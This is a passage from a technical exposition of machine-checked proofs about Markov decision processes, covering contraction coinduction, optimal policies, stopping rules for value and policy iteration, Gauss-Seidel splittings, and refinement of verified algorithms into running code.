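*Coinductive Proof Principles for Stochastic Processes* (Kozen, 2007) introduced the rule to replace analytic arguments with simpler algebraic ones. *Applications of Metric Coinduction* (Kozen and Ruozzi, 2009) extended it to Markov decision processes, among other subjects, and used it to prove that randomized strategies do no better than deterministic ones. In computer science, coinduction is a family of methods for proving facts about infinite objects such as endless streams of data. Kozen and Ruozzi justify the name by showing that their rule is an instance of the general theory of such methods, though using the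 rule does not require that theory.

Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, derived a version for inequalities, which they call contraction coinduction. Suppose $F$ is both monotone and a contraction, with fixed point $x^*$. Then

$$x\le F(x)\ \Rightarrow\ x\le x^*,\qquad\qquad F(x)\le x\ \Rightarrow\ x^*\le x$$

The left-hand implication follows by applying metric coinduction to the property "at least $x$". The point $x$ itself has this property. If $u\ge x$, then $F(u)\ge F(x)$ by monotonicity, and $F(x)\ge x$ by assumption, so $F(u)$ has it too. The property is also closed, because a limit of points that are at least $x$ is itself at least $x$. The other implication works the same way with "at most". In CertRL, the Coq proof that these properties are closed uses classical logic, which goes beyond Coq's basic rules.

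Applying $F$ once can therefore bound its fixed point without computing it. In the example, $B_*$ maps (10, 20) to (16.2, 20), which is at least as large in both states, so $\hat V$ is at least (10, 20). It maps (18, 20) to (17.64, 20), which is no larger in either state, so $\hat V$ is at most (18, 20). The optimal value in A, about 17.56, lies between 10 and 18.

### From the fixed point to the optimal policy

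Vajjha and colleagues follow Feys and colleagues in proving that $\hat V$ is the optimal value. They first show that no policy does better than $\hat V$.

1. For any policy σ and any guess $W$, $B_\sigma W\le B_*W$, because the best action is at least as good as the one σ chooses.
2. Take $W=V^\sigma$. Since $V^\sigma$ is a fixed point of $B_\sigma$, this gives $V^\sigma=B_\sigma V^\sigma\le B_*V^\sigma$.
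3. By contraction coinduction with $F=B_*$, $V^\sigma\le\hat V$.

We still need a policy whose value is $\hat V$. Let $\sigma_*$ be a greedy policy, which in each state picks an action that maximizes $Q_{\hat V}(s,a)$. Then $B_{\sigma_*}\hat V=B_*\hat V=\hat V$. Since $\hat V\le B_{\sigma_*}\hat V$, contraction coinduction with $F=B_{\sigma_*}$ gives $\hat V\le V^{\sigma_*}$. Together with the upper bound, this proves $V^{\sigma_*}=\hat V$.

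In this second half, $\hat V$ and $V^{\sigma_*}$ are equal because both are fixed points of $B_{\sigma_*}$, which has only one by Banach's theorem, so coinduction isn't needed. The coinduction rule is useful for the upper bound, since $V^\sigma$ is usually not a fixed point of $B_*$.

In the example, $\hat V$ is about (17.56, 20). With these values, "go" is worth 17.56 in A and "stay" is worth 16.80, so the greedy policy is "always go". More generally, the argument produces a single policy that is the best deterministic stationary policy from every starting state.

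### How the proofs compare

Contraction coinduction also gives the policy improvement theorem, which policy iteration depends on. If switching to a policy τ for one step never looks worse than following σ, that is, if $V^\sigma\le B_\tau V^\sigma$, then following τ forever is at least as good. With $F=B_\tau$, the conclusion $V^\sigma\le V^\tau$ is immediate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves it by applying the assumption again and again:

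$$\begin{aligned}V^\sigma(s)&\le\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[r_0+\gamma V^\sigma(s_1)\big]\\&\le\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2V^\sigma(s_2)\big]\\&\le\dots\le V^\tau(s)\end{aligned}$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. With σ as "always stay" and τ as "always go", the successive lines give 10, 16.2, 17.32 and 17.52 in A, and they approach 17.56.

The final dots omit a limit argument. One has to know that the partial sums converge to $V^\tau$, that the leftover term $\gamma^nV^\sigma(s_n)$ vanishes, and that the inequality still holds in the limit. Vajjha and colleagues point out that the proof of Banach's theorem already contains such a construction, so there is no reason to repeat it for each new inequality.

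They also compare Coq and English proofs that the greedy policy earns $\hat V$. The English proof has six numbered steps, and the Coq proof takes fifteen lines, including the statement. They judge that the two are roughly equal in length and make the same argument at the same level of abstraction. This is good evidence that the rule suits Coq, but it covers only one theorem, and they rewrote the English proof to match their own development as closely as possible. Both proofs also cite the contraction and monotonicity results without reproving them.

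In his dissertation, Vajjha remarks that formalization can lead to proofs simpler than their pen-and-paper equivalents, and he presents metric coinduction as a case where formal proofs clarified an established theory. Yet Feys and colleagues had already written the short proof without a proof assistant. Formalization gave Vajjha and colleagues a strong reason to choose the short proof over the textbook one.

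### The Isabelle version

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove the contraction property for bounded functions, so their proof also covers infinite sets of states. With infinitely many states, two functions may have no largest gap between their values, so distance is measured by the supremum of the gaps, the smallest number that no gap exceeds. The space of bounded functions is complete under this distance.

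In this setting, the transition probabilities of a policy become a bounded linear map $T_\pi$, which sends a function $W$ to its expected value after one step. When there are finitely many states, it is the transition matrix. The operator norm of a linear map is the largest factor by which it can stretch a function. $T_\pi$ has norm 1, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it and because averaging a constant returns the same constant. The Bellman operator is $B_\pi W=r_\pi+\gamma T_\pi W$, so

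$$B_\pi U-B_\pi W=\gamma\,T_\pi(U-W)$$

and the contraction property follows at once.

The norm also leads to a proof of the inverse formula for $V^\pi$ from the previous section. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives $(I-\gamma T_\pi)V^\pi=r_\pi$, where $I$ is the identity map. For a number $x$ of absolute value below 1, the geometric series $1+x+x^2+\dots$ equals $1/(1-x)$. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove the analogous result for any bounded linear map $A$ with norm below 1. The idea is that

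$$(I-A)(I+A+\dots+A^n)=I-A^{n+1}$$

and $A^{n+1}$ shrinks to zero. With $A=\gamma T_\pi$, this gives

$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,T_\pi^i\,r_\pi$$

For "always go" in the example, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.82&-0.72\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.22&8.78\\0&10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}17.56\\20\end{pmatrix}$$

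Each entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to a state. An agent that starts in A spends an expected 1.22 discounted steps in A and 8.78 in B.

Chevallier and Fleuriot obtain the same inverse by a longer argument. They use Gelfand's formula to define the spectral radius of a matrix $A$ as the limit of $\|A^n\|^{1/n}$, and prove that the series converges when the spectral radius is below 1. They describe the formal proof as lengthy. Since they also prove that a transition matrix has norm 1, the simpler criterion that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use would have been enough here.

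The inverse can also replace the coinduction used in Coq. Every term of the series has non-negative entries, so $(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}$ preserves order. If $v=B_*v$, then $v\ge r_\pi+\gamma T_\pi v$ for every stationary policy π. This rearranges to $(I-\gamma T_\pi)v\ge r_\pi$, and applying the inverse to both sides gives $v\ge V^\pi$. Chevallier and Fleuriot use order preservation to prove that a fixed point of the optimality operator must be the optimal value. Feys and colleagues derive order preservation from contraction coinduction applied to the map $X\mapsto I+\gamma T_\pi X$.

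Neither shortcut directly covers a policy that changes its rule from step to step, because such a policy's value is generally not the fixed point of a single $B_\pi$. The older expansion method still works for these policies. If $v=B_*v$, then $v\ge B_{\pi_0}v\ge B_{\pi_0}B_{\pi_1}v\ge\dots$ for any sequence of rules $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots$, and these terms converge to the value of using the rules in turn. Schäffeler's Isabelle source contains a lemma for one step of this kind of expansion. Proving the Isabelle theorem for its wider class of policies therefore requires some of the reasoning about sums that CertRL avoids.

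### The missing step in Puterman's textbook

Puterman defines the optimality operator as a supremum over decision rules, where a decision rule assigns an action, or a random choice of actions, to every state:

$$B_*v=\sup_\pi B_\pi v$$

The supremum is over functions, which are only partially ordered, so the supremum of two functions can differ from both. For example, the supremum of (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (3, 3). One therefore has to show that a single decision rule can reach the supremum in all states at once, or at least come close.

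Chevallier and Fleuriot found that Puterman uses this fact before he proves it. In the proof that a fixed point of $B_*$ must be the optimal value, he takes $v\le B_*v$ and concludes that for every ε > 0 some single π satisfies $v(s)\le(B_\pi v)(s)+\varepsilon$ in every state. He doesn't show that a decision rule attains the supremum until the end of his existence proof, and he does so under extra assumptions. They call the error minor. The later proof doesn't depend on the results that assumed this fact, so they could move that proof to the front and keep the rest of the argument.

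The reason the step works is that $(B_\pi v)(s)$ depends on π only through its action in $s$. Suppose that B in the example had a choice between "work", which earns 2, and "idle", which earns 0, and that both lead back to B. Against the guess (10, 20),

- "stay" with "work" gives (10, 20);
- "go" with "idle" gives (16.2, 18).

Their supremum is (16.2, 20), and the rule that combines "go" with "work" attains it. In any finite MDP, one can pick the best action in each state separately and combine the choices into one rule.

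Schäffeler and Abdulaziz describe the missing step as a proof that the operator is well defined, and give the same reason, that changing the action in one state does not affect the result in the others. In the Isabelle source, Schäffeler proves two facts separately. The first is that the supremum is a bounded function, since no entry of $B_\pi v$ can exceed the largest reward plus γ times the norm of $v$. The second is the ε-statement that Puterman needed: each state has an action within ε of the supremum, and choosing such an action in every state gives a deterministic rule that is within ε of the supremum in all states at once. Unlike the repair by Chevallier and Fleuriot, this one also covers infinitely many actions. Schäffeler also proves that allowing randomized rules leaves the supremum unchanged, because an average over actions can't exceed the supremum over them.

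With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose there is a single state with actions numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and action $n$ earns $1-1/n$ and leads back to the same state. At γ = 0.9, the supremum of the policies' values is 10, but every policy earns less. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore prove existence under the condition that, for every bounded $v$, some decision rule attains the supremum in $B_*v$. A rule that attains it when $v$ is the optimal value function is an optimal stationary policy, by the same fixed-point argument as for the greedy policy. The condition holds whenever each state has finitely many actions.

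Vajjha and colleagues are similarly imprecise in their written account of CertRL. They say that a best policy exists because there are only finitely many policies, but a finite partially ordered set need not have a greatest element. Their theorem about the greedy policy supplies the missing step.

### What fails at γ = 1

The monotonicity proof works unchanged at γ = 1, but the contraction proof then shows only that distances do not grow. That bound cannot be improved, because adding a constant $c$ to every entry of a guess adds $\gamma c$ to every entry of its image under either operator. At γ = 1, the images of the original and shifted guesses are therefore as far apart as the guesses themselves.

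Without contraction, Banach's conclusions no longer hold. In state B of the example, the Bellman equation becomes $x=2+x$, which has no solution. If B earned nothing, the equation would be $x=x$, which every number solves. Contraction coinduction would then be unsound as well. The guess 100 satisfies $100\le B_\pi(100)$, so the rule would give the false conclusion that a state with no rewards is worth at least 100. The linear map $I-T_\pi$ sends every constant function to zero, so it has no inverse.

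Schäffeler's source shows clearly where discounting enters. The first locale assumes only that γ is not negative, and it contains the definitions of both operators, their monotonicity and the ε-statement. A second locale adds γ < 1 before proving that infinite discounted sums converge. Chevallier and Fleuriot's paper is less clear. In the text, they describe a contraction as a map with $\|B_\pi u-B_\pi v\|\le\|u-v\|$, which also holds at γ = 1 and is too weak for Banach's theorem. The Isabelle theorem they print below includes the necessary factor γ.

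Some policies have well-defined values without discounting, such as those certain to reach a terminal state after a fixed number of steps. But Chevallier and Fleuriot's theorem that an optimal policy exists assumes γ < 1, and termination under one policy isn't enough to replace that assumption. For example, let B be a terminal state with value 0 and set γ = 1. For "always go", the operator in A becomes $x\mapsto0.2x$, which is still a contraction. The optimality operator also includes "stay", so it becomes $x\mapsto\max(1+x,\,0.2x)$, which is always larger than $x$ and therefore has no fixed point.

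## Value iteration and policy iteration with proved stopping rules

Value iteration converges to the optimal value function $V^*$, the fixed point of $B_*$, but generally only in the limit. A program has to stop after finitely many sweeps and return a policy, so its user needs a theorem about that policy, usually that it is ε-optimal, meaning that its value is within ε of $V^*$ in every state.

### When value iteration may stop

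Let $V$ be one iterate and $W=B_*V$ the next. The rule in Puterman's textbook is to stop as soon as

$$d(V,W)<\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

and return a policy π that is greedy for $W$, so that $B_\pi W=B_*W$. To see why π is ε-optimal, first compare $W$ with $V^*$. By the triangle inequality and the contraction property,

$$d(W,V^*)\le d(W,B_*W)+d(B_*W,V^*)\le\gamma\,d(V,W)+\gamma\,d(W,V^*)$$

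Moving the last term to the left gives $d(W,V^*)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d(V,W)$, which is less than ε/2 when the rule fires. The value of π satisfies the same bound, because $V^\pi=B_\pi V^\pi$ and therefore

$$d(V^\pi,W)\le d(B_\pi V^\pi,B_\pi W)+d(B_*W,W)\le\gamma\,d(V^\pi,W)+\gamma\,d(V,W)$$

So $V^\pi$ is within ε/2 of $W$, and $W$ is within ε/2 of $V^*$. The 2 in the rule pays for these two distances.

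In the running example with γ = 0.9, the iterates from zero begin (1, 2), (1.9, 3.8), (3.078, 5.42), and the greedy choice in A is "go" from the second iterate on. With ε = 0.05, the stopping threshold is about 0.00278. Sweep $n+1$ changes B by $2\times0.9^n$ and A by no more than that, so the test first succeeds at $n=63$, after 64 applications of $B_*$. The estimates are then about 17.54 and 19.98, each roughly 0.024 too low, which is close to the ε/2 allowed for error in the estimates. The greedy policy, "always go", is exactly optimal, and the last 62 sweeps served only to certify it. At γ = 0.99, the same ε takes 895 applications.

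Stopping when the greedy policy repeats would fail here, because "stay" is greedy for both (0, 0) and (1, 2), but staying forever has a value of only 10 in A.

A fixed threshold is also unsafe unless one accounts for γ. The pseudocode that Vajjha and colleagues give for value iteration stops when every value changes by less than θ, and describes the output as the value function of an optimal policy. They prove in Coq that value iteration converges in the limit, but they prove nothing about the result of stopping at a given θ. By the estimates above, the greedy policy is within $2\gamma\theta/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, which is 18θ at γ = 0.9. With θ = 2.5, value iteration on the example would stop after the first sweep and return "always stay", which loses 7.56 in A. If rewards were recorded in units a hundred times larger, the same mistake would occur at θ = 0.025.

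### The stopping rule in Isabelle

Chevallier and Fleuriot prove that the iterates converge to $V^*$, that some iterate passes the stopping test, that the resulting policy picks only available actions, and that its value is less than ε away from the optimum. They have to assume γ > 0 because the test divides by 2γ. In Isabelle, dividing by zero gives zero, so at γ = 0 the test would require a negative distance and never succeed.

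Their stopping time is "the least $n$ that passes the test", which describes a number without giving a procedure for finding it. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Verified Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes*, define a recursive function instead. Given a guess $V$, it checks whether

$$2\gamma\,d(V,B_*V)<\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$$

and either returns $B_*V$ or calls itself on $B_*V$. This form needs no division, and at γ = 0 it stops immediately, which is correct because a single sweep then gives the exact answer. The function also stops immediately if ε is zero or negative, since otherwise it might never halt.

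A recursive definition of this kind needs a proof that the recursion ends. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove this using the number of sweeps left before the test succeeds. This number is finite because the distance between consecutive iterates shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep, and each recursive call lowers the number by one. They prove the two ε/2 bounds as separate lemmas and combine them into the theorem about the policy.

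These stopping rules depend on γ < 1. As γ approaches 1, the threshold goes to zero, and without discounting, a small change between iterations no longer limits the error. Suppose a state leads to a goal with probability 0.001, to a dead end with probability 0.001, and otherwise back to itself. The probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5, but value iteration from zero gives 0.001 after one iteration, and a program that stops at changes below 0.01 would return that value. Schäffeler's dissertation lists ordinary value iteration among the unsound algorithms in probabilistic model checking, where it is common to ask for the probability of reaching a goal.

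### Why policy iteration finishes

Policy iteration computes $V^\sigma$ for its current policy σ exactly and then chooses a greedy policy τ for $V^\sigma$. Hence $B_\tau V^\sigma=B_*V^\sigma\ge V^\sigma$, and contraction coinduction gives $V^\tau\ge V^\sigma$, as in the previous section. Chevallier and Fleuriot use the inverse matrix instead, which has the advantage of showing how large the improvement is. Since $V^\tau=r_\tau+\gamma T_\tau V^\tau$,

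$$(I-\gamma T_\tau)(V^\tau-V^\sigma)=B_\tau V^\sigma-V^\sigma$$

Call the right-hand side $u$. It is the gain from using τ for one step and σ afterwards, and it has no negative entries. The series for the inverse starts with $I$ and has no negative terms, so

$$V^\tau-V^\sigma=(I-\gamma T_\tau)^{-1}u\ge u\ge0$$

In the example, policy iteration switches policy once, from "always stay" to "always go". Going once raises the value of A from 10 to 16.2, so $u=(6.2,0)$. Under "always go", the expected discounted number of visits to A is 1.22. Multiplying this by 6.2 gives 7.56, the total increase in A's value, from 10 to 17.56.

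Termination follows from the same formula. If $u$ is positive in some state, τ is strictly better there. If $u$ is zero everywhere, then $V^\sigma=B_*V^\sigma$, so σ is optimal. The algorithm therefore cannot repeat a policy before it finds an optimal one, and a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The number of policies is a very weak bound on running time, since 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million. The inequality $V^\tau\ge B_*V^\sigma$ is more informative because it means that one round of policy iteration improves the values at least as much as one sweep of value iteration from the same starting point.

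At γ = 5/9, "stay" and "go" are both worth 2.25 in A, so a program that chose freely between equally good actions could alternate between them forever. Chevallier and Fleuriot prevent this by keeping the old policy whenever it is still greedy in every state. An optimal policy is always greedy for its own values, so their algorithm keeps it and the test for an unchanged policy succeeds. They call each change a strict improvement, but their printed lemma states only that the new policy is "at least as good". Strictness follows from combining that lemma with the argument about $u$, or from their separate lemma that an unchanged policy is optimal.

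The version by Vajjha and colleagues stops when the values, rather than the policies, are equal, so ties between policies do not prevent it from stopping. Their introduction claims the policy improvement theorem, but a later list of main results includes convergence of policy iteration to a global optimum. They prove the improvement theorem and the finiteness of the set of policies in Coq, then argue in prose that the sequence of policies must stabilize. That last step is short, but without it the Coq proofs show only that the policies never get worse, not that the algorithm finds the best one. Chevallier and Fleuriot looked for a formal proof of termination in the Coq files and could not find one. Chevallier and Fleuriot's own proof therefore appears to be the first machine-checked proof that policy iteration ends with an optimal policy, even though CertRL, by Vajjha and colleagues, is earlier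 and claims the result.

### Modified policy iteration

Exact evaluation means solving a linear system, which is expensive when there are many states. Value iteration avoids this but searches for the best action in every state on every sweep. Modified policy iteration is a compromise. In each round it

1. finds a greedy policy π for the current guess $V$;
2. returns π if $d(V,B_*V)$ is below the usual threshold;
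3. otherwise replaces $V$ with $B_\pi^{m+1}V$, that is, applies the operator of this one policy $m+1$ times.

With $m=0$ this is value iteration, and as $m$ grows it approaches policy iteration. The number $m$ may differ from round to round.

The policy returned here is greedy for $V$, whereas the derivation above used one that is greedy for $W=B_*V$. The same bound holds because $W=B_\pi V$, and so

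$$d(V^\pi,W)\le\gamma\,d(V^\pi,V)\le\gamma\,d(V^\pi,W)+\gamma\,d(V,W)$$

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the algorithm terminates with an ε-optimal policy if the starting guess is conservative, meaning $V\le B_*V$. Since π is greedy, this means $V\le B_\pi V$. By monotonicity, further applications of $B_\pi$ never lower the guess, so the new guess $V'=B_\pi^{m+1}V$ is at least $B_*V$. It is also conservative, because $B_*V'\ge B_\pi V'\ge V'$, so $V'\le V^*$ by contraction coinduction. After each round, the guess therefore lies between the corresponding iterate of value iteration and $V^*$. Since the iterates of value iteration converge to $V^*$, the guess does too.

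Suppose each round of the example applies the policy's operator five times, starting from (0, 0). The first greedy policy is "stay", and the first round gives about (4.10, 8.19). From then on the greedy policy is "go". At ε = 0.05, the test succeeds after 13 rounds. By then the algorithm has searched for the best actions 14 times, compared with 64 for value iteration, though it has applied a policy's operator 65 times. The reduction in work is larger when states have many actions.

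The condition on the starting guess is easy to meet. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every entry of $V$ lowers $B_*V$ by only $\gamma c$, so any guess becomes conservative once $(1-\gamma)c$ is at least the largest entry of $V-B_*V$. For example, $B_*$ lowers (100, 100) to (91, 92). The largest drop is 9, so subtracting $c=90$ is enough and gives the valid starting guess (10, 10). The Isabelle development also includes an instance of the algorithm whose starting guess provably meets the condition.

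### Gauss-Seidel value iteration

Ordinary value iteration computes every new value from the old guess. The Gauss-Seidel version overwrites values as it goes, so a state late in the sweep already uses the new values of earlier states. If the sweep visits B before A, the first sweep from zero sets B to 2. Going from A is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, which is more than the 1 from staying. The first three iterates for (A, B) are

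- (1.44, 2);
- (2.995, 3.8);
- (4.442, 5.42).

Visiting A first would give the same numbers as ordinary value iteration, because B never uses the value of A. Even in the better order, meeting the stopping rule takes 64 sweeps at ε = 0.05, since B depends only on its own old value. The method helps more when a long chain of states leads to a reward. A sweep that starts at the reward carries its value along the whole chain, while ordinary value iteration moves it one state per sweep. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz say that Gauss-Seidel converges at least as fast as value iteration and in practice often needs substantially fewer iterations.

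To prove convergence, they follow Puterman in treating the method as a matrix splitting. The values of a fixed policy π solve $(I-\gamma T_\pi)v=r_\pi$. A splitting writes the matrix as $I-\gamma T_\pi=Q_\pi-R_\pi$ and turns the equation into the iteration

$$G_\pi(v)=Q_\pi^{-1}(r_\pi+R_\pi v)$$

The splitting is regular if $Q_\pi^{-1}$ and $R_\pi$ have no negative entries. A fixed point of $G_\pi$ satisfies $(Q_\pi-R_\pi)v=r_\pi$, so it is $V^\pi$. Choosing $Q_\pi=I$ and $R_\pi=\gamma T_\pi$ gives the ordinary Bellman operator.

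For Gauss-Seidel, number the states in the order of the sweep and write $T_\pi=T^L_\pi+T^U_\pi$. The strictly lower triangular part $T^L_\pi$ contains transitions to states earlier in the sweep, and $T^U_\pi$ contains all the others. An in-place sweep from $v$ to $w$ satisfies

$$w=r_\pi+\gamma T^L_\pi w+\gamma T^U_\pi v$$

which is the splitting with $Q_\pi=I-\gamma T^L_\pi$ and $R_\pi=\gamma T^U_\pi$. For "go" with the states in the order (B, A),

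$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.72&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.18\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}R=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0.648&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $Q^{-1}R$ add up to 0.9 and 0.828, so its norm is 0.9 and $G_\pi$ is a contraction with that factor.

### The gap in the textbook proof

The algorithm also has to choose actions, so its operator is $G_*v=\sup_\pi G_\pi v$, with the supremum taken state by state. Puterman assumes without proof that a single decision rule attains this supremum in all states. This holds for the Bellman operator because the action in one state doesn't affect the values computed for the others, but in Gauss-Seidel it can affect the states updated later. For example, if B again has the choice between "work" and "idle", earning 2 and 0, then starting from zero, "go" in A is worth 1.44 after "work" in B and 0 after "idle".

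The assumption does not hold for all regular splittings. In the original example, B has one action and the only policies are "stay" and "go". Suppose "go" uses the Gauss-Seidel splitting and "stay" uses a splitting that solves B's equation outright. For "stay", $Q$ has diagonal entries 1 for A and 0.1 for B, and the only non-zero entry of $R$ is 0.9, for A. Both splittings are regular, and $Q^{-1}R$ has norm 0.9 in each case. Starting from zero, "go" gives (1.44, 2) and "stay" gives (1, 20). Their supremum is (1.44, 20), which neither policy attains.

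Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore assume attainment in their theorem about splittings, along with a uniform bound below 1 on the norms of $Q_\pi^{-1}R_\pi$. They then prove attainment for Gauss-Seidel by building the decision rule one state at a time, in the order of the sweep. Suppose a rule $\pi^*$ is best for every state before $s$, and let $a$ be the best action in $s$ given those earlier choices. They show that changing $\pi^*$ to take action $a$ in $s$ gives a rule that is best for every state up to and including $s$.

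To see why, take any other rule π. Its new value in $s$ is

$$r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{t<s}P(t\mid s,\pi(s))\,(G_\pi v)(t)+\gamma\sum_{t\ge s}P(t\mid s,\pi(s))\,v(t)$$

Replacing $(G_\pi v)(t)$ with $(G_{\pi^*}v)(t)$ for the earlier states cannot lower this, since $\pi^*$ is best there and probabilities are not negative. Replacing the action $\pi(s)$ with $a$ cannot lower it either. The choice in $s$ does not change the earlier entries, because they depend only on actions in states up to their own position. The Isabelle file *Theory Splitting_Methods_Fin* contains a lemma that supports this kind of reasoning: if two guesses agree on all states before $s$, a strictly lower triangular map sends them to functions with the same value in $s$. Repeating the step for each state gives a rule that is best in every state. In the example with "work" and "idle", this procedure first chooses "work" in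 B and then "go" in A.

Puterman also gives no proof that the final policy is ε-optimal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove this after changing the algorithm's last step. The textbook algorithm gets the policy from an ordinary greedy step against the final values. The verified version instead uses one more Gauss-Seidel sweep, which keeps updating the values while it records the best actions. The two steps can choose different actions. For example, with the guess (0, 0), an ordinary greedy step picks "stay" in A, while a Gauss-Seidel step that visits B first picks "go". With the new last step, the proof for ordinary value iteration works with $G_\pi$ and $G_*$ in place of $B_\pi$ and $B_*$.

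The textbook's last step is also safe for Gauss-Seidel, although Schäffeler and Abdulaziz say they need to change it for the proof. Let $w$ be the result of an in-place sweep from $v$. The value $w(s)$ already uses the new values of the states before $s$, so computing $(B_*w)(s)$ only replaces $v(t)$ with $w(t)$ for $s$ and the states after it. Hence $d(B_*w,w)\le\gamma\,d(v,w)$. The original ε-optimality proof uses no other fact about consecutive iterates, so an ordinary greedy policy for $w$ is also ε-optimal. This argument requires $R_\pi$ to have norm at most γ, which regular splittings do not guarantee in general. The missing attainment proof was a real gap in the textbook, but changing the last step does not correct any wrong output.

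### Problems with a fixed number of steps

If the agent acts for exactly $N$ steps, there is no limit to take and no need for γ < 1. Backward induction starts at the end, with a final reward $r_N(s)$ for the state in which the agent finishes, and works towards the beginning:

$$u_N(s)=r_N(s),\qquad u_t(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove in Isabelle that $u_0$ is the best expected total over all policies, including those with memory and random choices. The maximizing actions form an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the step number. The printed definition of the total does not discount the final reward, but the recursion discounts it $N$ times. The two agree when γ = 1, which Schäffeler and Abdulaziz call the typical case, or when there is no final reward. The formal theorem must either use a different definition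 or assume one of these cases, because Isabelle would reject any proof of the general claim.

With γ = 1, three steps and no final reward, the example gives

- $u_2=(1,2)$;
- $u_1=(2,4)$;
- $u_0=(3.6,6)$.

An agent in A should go when three steps remain and stay when one or two remain, which is the same plan as in the earlier three-step example with γ = 0.9.

Vajjha and colleagues state the same recursion in terms of $B_*$ in their finite-horizon theorem. Let $V_n$ be the best expected total discounted reward over $n$ steps, where the agent may use a different deterministic rule at each step. Then $V_0=0$ and $V_{n+1}=B_*V_n$. To prove this, they split a sequence of rules into the first rule and the rest. The rest contributes its value, averaged over the next state and multiplied by γ. Averaging preserves order, so the same continuation is best for every first rule, and maximizing over the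 first rule gives $B_*V_n$.

Value iteration from zero therefore solves a series of finite-horizon problems exactly. In the running example, the third iterate, (3.078, 5.42), is the best discounted total over three steps. Vajjha and colleagues describe this theorem as closer to real implementations than their limit theorem, because programs always run for finitely many steps. But a program that stops after $n$ sweeps is usually meant to approximate the infinite-horizon problem, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of that approximation. In the example, the best two-step plan from A is to stay both times, but staying forever earns 10 when 17.56 is possible.

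## From proved algorithm to running program

The stopping theorem for value iteration is about a mathematical function that turns one real-valued function on the states into another. A computer cannot run this function directly, because a real number may have infinitely many digits and the definition doesn't specify how to find the maximum over all actions or how to store the transition probabilities. Programmers have to fill in these details, and they make mistakes. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that mcsta, a tool for analysing probabilistic systems, implements a published algorithm for expected rewards in a way that diverges on some inputs. The paper also mentions an omission in published pseudocode that causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set,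 so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

### Refining value iteration

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz get from the function to a program by stepwise refinement, a method that Niklaus Wirth described in 1971. Each step replaces a mathematical object with something closer to a data structure and comes with a proof that the results still agree. Suppose an array $x$ stores one number per state, and write $[x]$ for the value function it represents. A procedure "sweep" on arrays correctly implements the Bellman optimality operator if, for every array $x$,

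$$[\text{sweep}(x)]=B_*[x]$$

By induction, $n$ sweeps then correspond to $n$ applications of $B_*$. If the stopping test and the choice of actions also agree with their abstract versions, the program stops at the same point as the abstract algorithm and returns the same policy. The ε-optimality theorem then applies to the program without a new convergence proof.

For value iteration, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz start from the recursive function that applies $B_*$ until the stopping test succeeds. They first show that finite maps, which are lookup tables with finitely many keys, can represent the rewards and transitions, and that finite sets can represent the available actions. Isabelle's library describes the behaviour of a map in locales, for example that looking up a key returns the value last stored under it, and provides implementations such as balanced trees and hash maps. The correctness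 proofs use only the described behaviour, so one can exchange the data structure without changing the proofs.

The final version stores an MDP as an array with one entry per state. Each entry is a red-black tree, a search tree that keeps itself roughly balanced so that lookups stay fast, and it maps each action to its reward and transitions. The running example becomes an array with two entries:

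- entry 0, for A: "stay" ↦ reward 1, to state 0 with probability 1; "go" ↦ reward 0, to state 0 with probability 1/5 and to state 1 with probability 4/5;
- entry 1, for B: the only action ↦ reward 2, to state 1 with probability 1.

Mathematically, the array and the trees are both finite maps. Isabelle's code generator has a built-in way to replace mathematical structures with data structures, but it doesn't allow different choices for the same structure in different parts of a program. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore used locales. Their first version also encoded the set of states as a type, so all states had to be known when the program was compiled. They had hoped that an existing Isabelle tool would automatically convert the theorems to use ordinary sets, but it could not handle statements about arbitrary probability spaces.

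The code generator then translates the refined definitions into Standard ML, a functional programming language whose definitions look much like Isabelle's. Policy iteration also has to solve linear equations. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz do this with a Gauss-Jordan elimination procedure that René Thiemann and Akihisa Yamada had already verified in Isabelle.

### What remains unverified

The proofs cover the definitions inside Isabelle. A user who runs the program also relies on

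- the parser, which reads a problem from a file and passes it to the solver;
- the code generator, whose output the Isabelle kernel does not check;
- the Standard ML compiler and its libraries, including arithmetic on integers of any length;
- the operating system and the hardware.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz call the parser unverified. It is probably the weakest of these components because it was written for this project, while the code generator and the compiler are used in many others. If the parser read the reward in B as 1 instead of 2, the solver would correctly find that staying in A is optimal for the MDP it received. In the real MDP, the value of that policy starting from A is 7.56 below the optimum.

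### Exact fractions and floating-point numbers

The refinement condition requires exact equality, so the arithmetic has to be exact. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz represent numbers as fractions of integers. This is enough for value iteration because adding, multiplying and comparing fractions never produces anything but fractions. However, the fractions grow. Value iteration from zero on the running example, with γ = 9/10, gives these values:

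| Sweep | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
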